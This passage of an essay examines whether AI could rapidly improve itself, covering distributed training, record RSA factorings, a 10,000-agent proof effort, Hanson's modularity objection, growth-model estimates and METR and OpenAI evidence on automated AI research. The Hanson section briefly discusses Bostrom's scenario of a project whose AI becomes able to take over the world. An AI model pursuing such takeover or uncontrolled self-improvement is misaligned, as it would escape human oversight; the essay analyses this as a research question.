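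Ordinary training is harder to spread across sites. Each site has a copy of the network, calculates how its own batch of examples should change the weights, and averages the result with the other sites before the next step. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, each site must send 140 GB per step, which takes about 19 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the calculation takes 10 seconds, the chips are idle 99% of the time.

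The remedy is for sites to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains alone for about 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. In tests that trained small language models on eight groups of chips, DiLoCo worked as well as combining changes at every step. In the example above, 500 steps take 83 minutes, so a 19-minute exchange leaves the chips idle only about a fifth of the time. Each site must still have enough chips to hold and train the whole model.

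Gwern thinks that even a purpose-built data centre stops gaining from more chips at around a million, because of communication delays and Amdahl's law. He also describes a possible future in which the best training methods consist of millions of small steps that must happen in order. One training run might then be able to use only a hundred chips, and adding more would slow it down. Speed per step would matter far more than the number of machines. If a special chip took 1 ms per step and ordinary chips took 50 ms, a run that lasted half a year on the special chip would take 25 years on ordinary ones. Gwern gives this future a probability of less than 25%, but if it came about, premise 3 would be true of training even for a single general network.

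Modularity can help a system use scattered computers. If the modules exchange only short messages, as an agent's language model and tools do, they can run in different places with little loss. A large network whose layers constantly depend on one another has to stay on closely connected chips. The sceptics' modules therefore have an advantage here if they interact as little as the rooms in Simon's insulated building.

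### The factoring records

Factoring large numbers is an example of a job with unlike parts. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two primes that multiply to give a large number *N*. The usual method for the largest numbers, the general number field sieve, looks for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by *N*. For example, if *N* is 91, then 10² = 100 leaves a remainder of 9, which is 3². So 91 divides (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), which gives its factors, 7 and 13.

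For a large *N*, nobody can find such a pair directly. The program first chooses suitable formulas, then collects billions of partial results, called relations. This second stage, sieving, is easy to split among machines because each can search a different range. Finally, the program works out which relations combine into a pair of squares. This requires solving an enormous system of equations, during which the machines must exchange results repeatedly.

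In 2020 a team factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number, using tens of thousands of machines around the world. According to Schneier's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), sieving took the equivalent of 2,450 years on one processor core, and solving the equations took 250. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that this took the equivalent of about 4,900 days on one graphics chip, including 3,813 for sieving and 467 for solving the equations. With many chips, the main computation took about two weeks. It would have cost about $414,000 at market prices, but Lu used otherwise idle capacity.

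Later that month Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, used Claude and up to 2,048 high-end graphics chips to factor an 896-bit number, as Freedom Bunker's *Germany Investigates Whether RSA-2048 Has Been Cracked* (2026) reports. By the standard formula, the computation for the number field sieve grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)).

Compared with an 829-bit number, an 862-bit number takes about 2.6 times as much computation to factor, and an 896-bit number takes about 7 times as much. Factoring one of the 2,048-bit keys that protect much of the web would take about 35 billion times as much computation as factoring the 896-bit number.

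This cost grows faster than any polynomial in the number of bits, but much more slowly than by doubling with each bit. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, rates an 862-bit RSA number as about as secure as a 74-bit key that an attacker has to guess. With a thousand times the hardware, the attacker could guess a key about 10 bits longer, or factor an RSA number of about 1,130 bits instead of 862. Both tasks are hard search problems, but extra hardware helps much more with factoring because it has a better method.

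The record also depended on software. Lu used no new mathematical method. AI agents called Devin helped him move an existing program onto graphics chips and tune it, which he estimates made sieving about ten times cheaper. Suitable chips already existed in large numbers, so the agents had in effect created an overhang. By Amdahl's law, however, making sieving ten times cheaper again would cut the total cost by a factor of only about 3.3 if nothing else changed.

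As with RSA-129, a better method can help more than a large increase in hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes a 2026 attack by researchers in San Diego and Nancy that reduces the work of breaking a 1,024-bit key from about 2⁸⁰ operations to 2⁶⁵, which is equivalent to using about 33,000 times as many machines. The attack works only on the "textbook" form of RSA, and the attacker must first get billions of answers from a system that uses the key. A limit on how many queries that system answers can therefore block the attack, however much computing power the attacker has.

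### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with the speed at some point becoming infinite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, checked in Lean, that it can. The proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

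About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's figures of 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens for this problem. If all the agents worked throughout, each wrote about 41 tokens a second. A single agent writing at that speed would have needed about 100 years to write as much. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

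On average, each agent sent a message about every 20 minutes and wrote about 48,000 tokens between messages. Agents that communicate so little could run in data centres on different continents.

It is harder to say how much the 10,000 agents achieved that fewer could not have. If their attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 1,000 agents would have needed about ten times as long, or five weeks. If most of the work was one long chain of ideas, 1,000 might have finished almost as quickly. Some of the work clearly happened in order. After about 50 hours, the agents found a breakdown in the simpler Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction, and the effort then turned to Navier–Stokes. Writing the proof in a form that Lean could check took another 17 hours. If more agents had made the discovery instantaneous but had not sped up this last stage, the whole job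 would have been only about six times as fast.

The same effort also covered the other open Millennium Prize problems and a few more, using about 300 billion tokens in all. P versus NP, one of the Millennium problems, was still open three months later. So identical copies with similar resources can solve one famous problem in days and fail on another, which is what we would expect if the benefit of more hardware depends mostly on the problem.

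Mathematicians also dispute who deserves credit. OpenAI says it started the run on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. In Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had spent months on the problem, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the agents started with a hint about which method would succeed, they had far less to search, and the run is weaker evidence of what 10,000 copies can do by themselves.

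## Whether a system of many parts could improve itself quickly

To improve an AI, researchers have to think of ideas, write code, launch training runs, watch them for faults and interpret the results. The AI itself may also have many parts. So even if extra hardware made an AI far more productive, sceptics could still argue that too many things would have to get better at once for it to improve itself quickly.

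### Hanson's argument

Hanson made this case in 2014, in response to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Hanson understood Bostrom to be imagining one project with a tiny share of the world's resources, whose AI improves within weeks from being outmatched by a single person to being able to take over the world. His objection has five premises.

1. Intelligence is the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks.
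2. Doing well across a wide range of tasks takes thousands of good modules, and so does innovating well across that range.
3. No single change improves most of them. Overall architecture matters much less than getting a lot of details right.
4. A project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets can't make that many improvements.
5. The rest of the world is improving its modules too, and better tools help it almost as much as they help the project.

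Conclusion: no single project can improve its AI vastly faster than everyone else improves theirs.

The fifth premise creates a dilemma for a secretive project. If it keeps its improvements to itself, rivals can't build on them, but it gives up the income from selling them. Hanson compares Bostrom's project to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who tries to invent industry alone, when industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

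His conclusion applies only to a local explosion, and he allows one exception, copying a human brain in software. A copy that almost works is of little use, so the first one that works could bring a sudden gain.

### Improving every module at once

The third premise rests partly on Hanson's nine years as an AI researcher, which ended in the early 1990s. He never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another in that time. Neural networks have since given engineers a way to improve many abilities together. Forethought cites a finding that the computing needed to train an image recogniser to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. Many separate insights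 probably contributed, as Hanson would expect. But each one improved a network that every task uses, so developers didn't need a separate insight for each module.

An AI could also work on all the modules at once. Suppose AI becomes as good as expert researchers and costs about as much to run as today's systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's computers could then do the work of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies employ thousands. If broad ability takes 5,000 modules, a company with 2,000 researchers can't assign even one person to each, but with two million AI researchers it could assign 400 to each. The fourth premise also no longer fits the size of AI projects. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are investing more, as a share of the US economy, than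 the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

The fifth premise has held up better, because several companies have similar models and all of them can run copies. It is weaker if a company uses its best model for months before anyone else can. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic had not released the models behind its recent acceleration.

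In 2019, Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, described a different kind of rapid improvement. He pictured AI as many separate services, each with a limited job. One might propose network designs, another prepare data and a third run tests. Together they could automate AI development, including the development of better services, without any single system rewriting itself. A company that sold a better data service would speed up the work of every developer who bought it, and some of those developers would build the next generation of services.

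On this view, modularity has more effect on which systems improve than on how quickly they improve. Drexler agrees with Hanson that progress would be spread across many systems, but doesn't conclude that it would be slow. How fast it could be depends on whether one slow service holds up the others.

### How much one weak part matters

Economists have a standard formula for combining unlike parts. If part *i* has improved by a factor *g*ᵢ and has weight *w*ᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the gain for the whole is

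*G* = (*w*₁*g*₁^*ρ* + *w*₂*g*₂^*ρ* + …)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one part makes up for a shortage of another. It is very large if the parts are interchangeable and zero if every part is indispensable.

Suppose a system has ten equal parts, and nine improve a thousandfold while the tenth doesn't improve. If *σ* is 0.5, then *ρ* is −1. The sum in brackets is 0.9/1,000 + 0.1/1, or 0.1009, and raising it to the power −1 gives a gain of 9.9. The last column of the table shows what happens if the tenth part then improves tenfold.

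| Elasticity *σ* | Gain with the tenth part stuck | Gain if the tenth part improves tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 900 | 901 |
| 2 | 816 | 828 |
| 1 | 501 | 631 |
| 0.61 | 31 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 9.9 | 92 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 0 (every part indispensable) | 1 | 10 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law. Improving the nine good parts a further millionfold would raise the total only from 9.9 to 10, while improving the weak part tenfold would raise it to 92. The sceptics' argument therefore holds only if the parts are poor substitutes for one another and the weak part stays weak even though working on it has become by far the best use of everyone's effort.

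Nobody has measured the elasticity between the modules of an AI. The nearest figures come from models of economic growth, which usually set elasticity between 0.5 and 0.67, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Those figures are based on how well machines and workers replace each other across whole economies. In the table, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.61 triples the gain.

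### When improvements feed on themselves

Forethought's model of a software explosion starts when AI can do all AI software research, and it keeps hardware fixed. Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the AI's efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second and third doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Continued indefinitely, that pattern would produce infinitely many doublings within eight months.

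In the model, *r* is the number of times the software doubles each time the total amount of research doubles. Each doubling of the software takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days when *r* is 3, and 41, 55, 74 and 100 days when *r* is 0.7. Even the slower case, which counts as a fizzle, improves the software about thirtyfold in under a year.

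Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate for computer chess is 0.8. Forethought's own guess for AI software as a whole is between 1 and 4, but it lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power was also growing when the past improvements happened. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI. They calculate that full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half if *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress.

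AI research is not fully automated yet, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much advances in AI already speed up further AI research. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. By their calculation, progress would keep accelerating without more people or computers if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising.

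They also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. AI might get better very quickly at the kind of optimisation that AI research rewards while improving slowly at other valuable work. An intelligence explosion could then be limited to a few modules.

### Research as a set of tasks

The simplest growth models treat all research effort as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and combines them using the substitution formula, with an elasticity of 0.61.

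In this model, AI can improve by learning to do more of the tasks or by doing more work per unit of computing on the tasks it can already do. The slower of these sets the long-run pace. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck. If it only learns new tasks, the same computers have to cover more work, so each task gets less of their time.

A weak part limits research less here than in the ten-part example, because people can move to work on it. Suppose AI does 90% of the tasks and has as much computing as it could use. If nobody moved, then by the formula, research could reach at most about 37 times its original level. But the people who used to do the automated tasks can join the remaining 10%, which raises the limit to about 370 times.

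Tadepalli measures how fast AI is learning new tasks using METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. An explosion requires the returns for new tasks and for efficiency to both be above 1, and the central estimates are 3.45 and 1.07 respectively.

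Both figures are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of plausible inputs. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1, and in 80%, the return on efficiency was the lower of the two. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability.

The estimate for new tasks assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. This weakness matters a great deal to the sceptics' case because it rules out the possibility that AI stays bad at some short task for years, which is what would happen if one module were hard to improve.

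*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a part of the work that better AI can't remove. In the model, a fixed share of the decisions in any project are so new that the AI can't guess what people want, so a person has to specify it. In one simulation where 30% of decisions were new, a much better agent cut the human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but no agent could have cut it below 0.3. Liang notes that the limit would not hold for an AI that chose its own goals, or for one that learned during a project, because the share of new decisions would shrink as it worked.

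### Computers for experiments

However much thinking an AI does about AI research, it still needs computers to test its ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the rate at which algorithms improve as

*θA*^*φ* × *F*(*K*, *L*)^*λ*.

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* is the computing available for experiments, *L* is the combined research labour of people and AI, and *θ* is a constant. *F* is the substitution formula with two parts. The exponent *φ* describes whether better algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find, and *λ* allows for researchers duplicating one another's work.

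Suppose *K* stays fixed while AI labour grows. If labour and computing substitute well for each other (*σ* above 1), an explosion happens if *φ* + *λ* is greater than 1, which may well be true. If they substitute poorly (*σ* below 1), it happens only if *φ* alone is greater than 1. But if *φ* were greater than 1, a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

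Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, from 27 yearly records of staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies responded by buying far more of it per researcher. This gives an estimate of 2.58, which suggests that the two are good substitutes. But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as big as the largest current models, and the price of such an experiment has risen faster than pay. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing, the estimate was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is not statistically different from zero, and a value of zero would mean that more researchers couldn't make up for a lack of experiments.

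So the same records support opposite answers, and they are also sparse. Whitfill and Wu had only one reported figure for how computing was divided between research and training, a ratio of 1 to 3 at OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year.

Which of the two answers is right depends largely on how much researchers can learn about big models from small ones. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. Better algorithms would also let researchers run an experiment of a given size with less computing. But some ideas that help small models may not help large ones. Chan and colleagues consider the question open until companies publish more data.

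### Dividing research among copies

A factory with twice as many workers and machines can make twice as many robots, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that growth models neglect this difference. Most of them assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, but also that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

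AI research has similar limits. An experiment has steps that must run one after another, and extra computers can't reduce their number. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. Copies of an AI are easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share records instantly, but they also have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

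Trammell calls the tools for dividing and recombining research "parallelization technology", such as software that lets a team of agents work together. Effective research then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology, as in the last row of the substitution table. There are three cases.

- If the means of working together improve at least as fast as the supply of AI research grows, the usual models are right.
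- If they improve more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion happens but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, for the same length of time, and finding the size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. OpenAI's run with 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't show what that size is, because OpenAI has not published a comparison with smaller groups.

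### How long each round takes

Improvements can compound only when one round of improvement ends and the next begins. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the "generation time". Many growth models treat improvement as continuous, which leaves out this delay and lets their curves easily reach infinity on a particular date. Ord proves that with separate rounds, this can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, however large the improvement in each round.

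He illustrates the extreme case with a model that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1985. In the model, AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doublings take one year, six months, three months and so on, and computer speed becomes infinite after four years.

Suppose instead that no round can take less than three months. After four years the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and from then on their speed increases 16-fold every year. That growth is finite, but most people would still call it an explosion. Ord thinks it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI takes over the research and rounds get shorter, continue at a very fast but steady rate once rounds can't get any shorter, and level off as the improvements run out.

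A round of improvement takes much longer for some parts of an AI than for others. In Ord's examples, rewriting an agent's harness takes seconds, designing a better training run takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. An agent could rewrite its own harness thousands of times in a day, but it would probably soon run out of improvements if the language model inside stayed the same. Quick rounds in one part are therefore not enough to keep the whole system improving quickly, and the slower parts may limit its speed. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. Developers can shorten these rounds by using better training methods to finish sooner rather than to build a larger model, or by repeatedly improving one model after its main training.

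### Acceleration at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the whole self-improvement loop comes from an assessment METR published in November 2026, after about 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. The blogger thezvi quotes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing and staff, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

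METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration in Anthropic's model improvement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the acceleration comes from the use of AI. If so, Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR also looked for limits on ideas, data and computing, including computing for experiments, and found no evidence that any of them would stop further progress in the next 12 months. Its researchers are not confident about this, because their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more.

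Readers cannot verify much of this. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR accepts no payment for its work, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and took out most of the evidence METR found most informative. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work.

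Even so, the figures suggest that slow parts are holding Anthropic back. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. But if they were right, and the company as a whole was only twice as fast, Amdahl's law would put the sped-up work at about 55% of the total, assuming the rest did not speed up. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from before the assessment, describes a similar gap, estimating that speeding up engineering 1.6 times had sped up AI progress only about 1.15 times.

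People also still do the hardest parts. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view this way: AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. But people's share of the work is shrinking. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, which show that the proportion of research and development AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

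### Strong and weak parts at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates how often agents finished, without further help, the research tasks that the company's staff gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate was lower for tasks of four to eight hours, rising from 13% to 35%.

The rates differ greatly by type of work. The table also includes figures from two news reports on the same research, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

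| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

Suppose an agent has to launch a run, monitor it and analyse the result, and its success at each step is independent of the others. It would complete all three without help about 16% of the time. Perfect monitoring would raise that only to 20%, but perfect launching would raise it to 46%. This is the clearest evidence of weak parts in the research process. However, staff choose which tasks to hand over, and that choice may have changed as the models improved, so some of the rise since March may not be due to better agents.

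The effect on overall capability is harder to see. By October, agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5. But on OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index, its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI measured for leading models since late 2024. The comparison is rough, and much of the effect may be still to come, because most of the growth in agents' work came after June 2026.

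OpenAI also asked research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team. If that answer is accurate, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, which is far less than the increase in agents' working hours would suggest.

The company's September report said that tasks that are hard to automate may be a constraint, since they take up a growing share of researchers' time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that agents rarely did high-level planning.

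### Whether ideas are the weak part

OpenAI's success rates are for tasks that people chose and assigned to agents. An agent could do well on all of them and still be poor at deciding what to try. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers think agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that people must check closely before using it on a larger scale.

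OpenAI also asked who had thought of the main ideas behind two recent models. The researchers who worked on the early stage of training credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said Codex had supplied key insights. Another had the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for either model.

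These answers suggest that agents have improved the testing of ideas far more than the supply of them. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's researchers now spend one day instead of several on testing experimental tools. In a poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with both a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. But faster testing will help less and less if good ideas are scarce. The evidence about ideas comes only from researchers' memories, and people may underrate an agent's part in ideas they consider their own.

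AI's judgement also appears to be improving. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that, in some situations, AI systems already predict better than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. In an early demonstration, an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference.

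Better judgement would also ease any shortage of computing power for experiments, because researchers would waste less of it on poor ideas. But predicting which of several ideas will work is easier than deciding what a whole laboratory should work on. OpenAI's staff still consider themselves better than AI at picking promising research directions, although one had no confidence that this would last.
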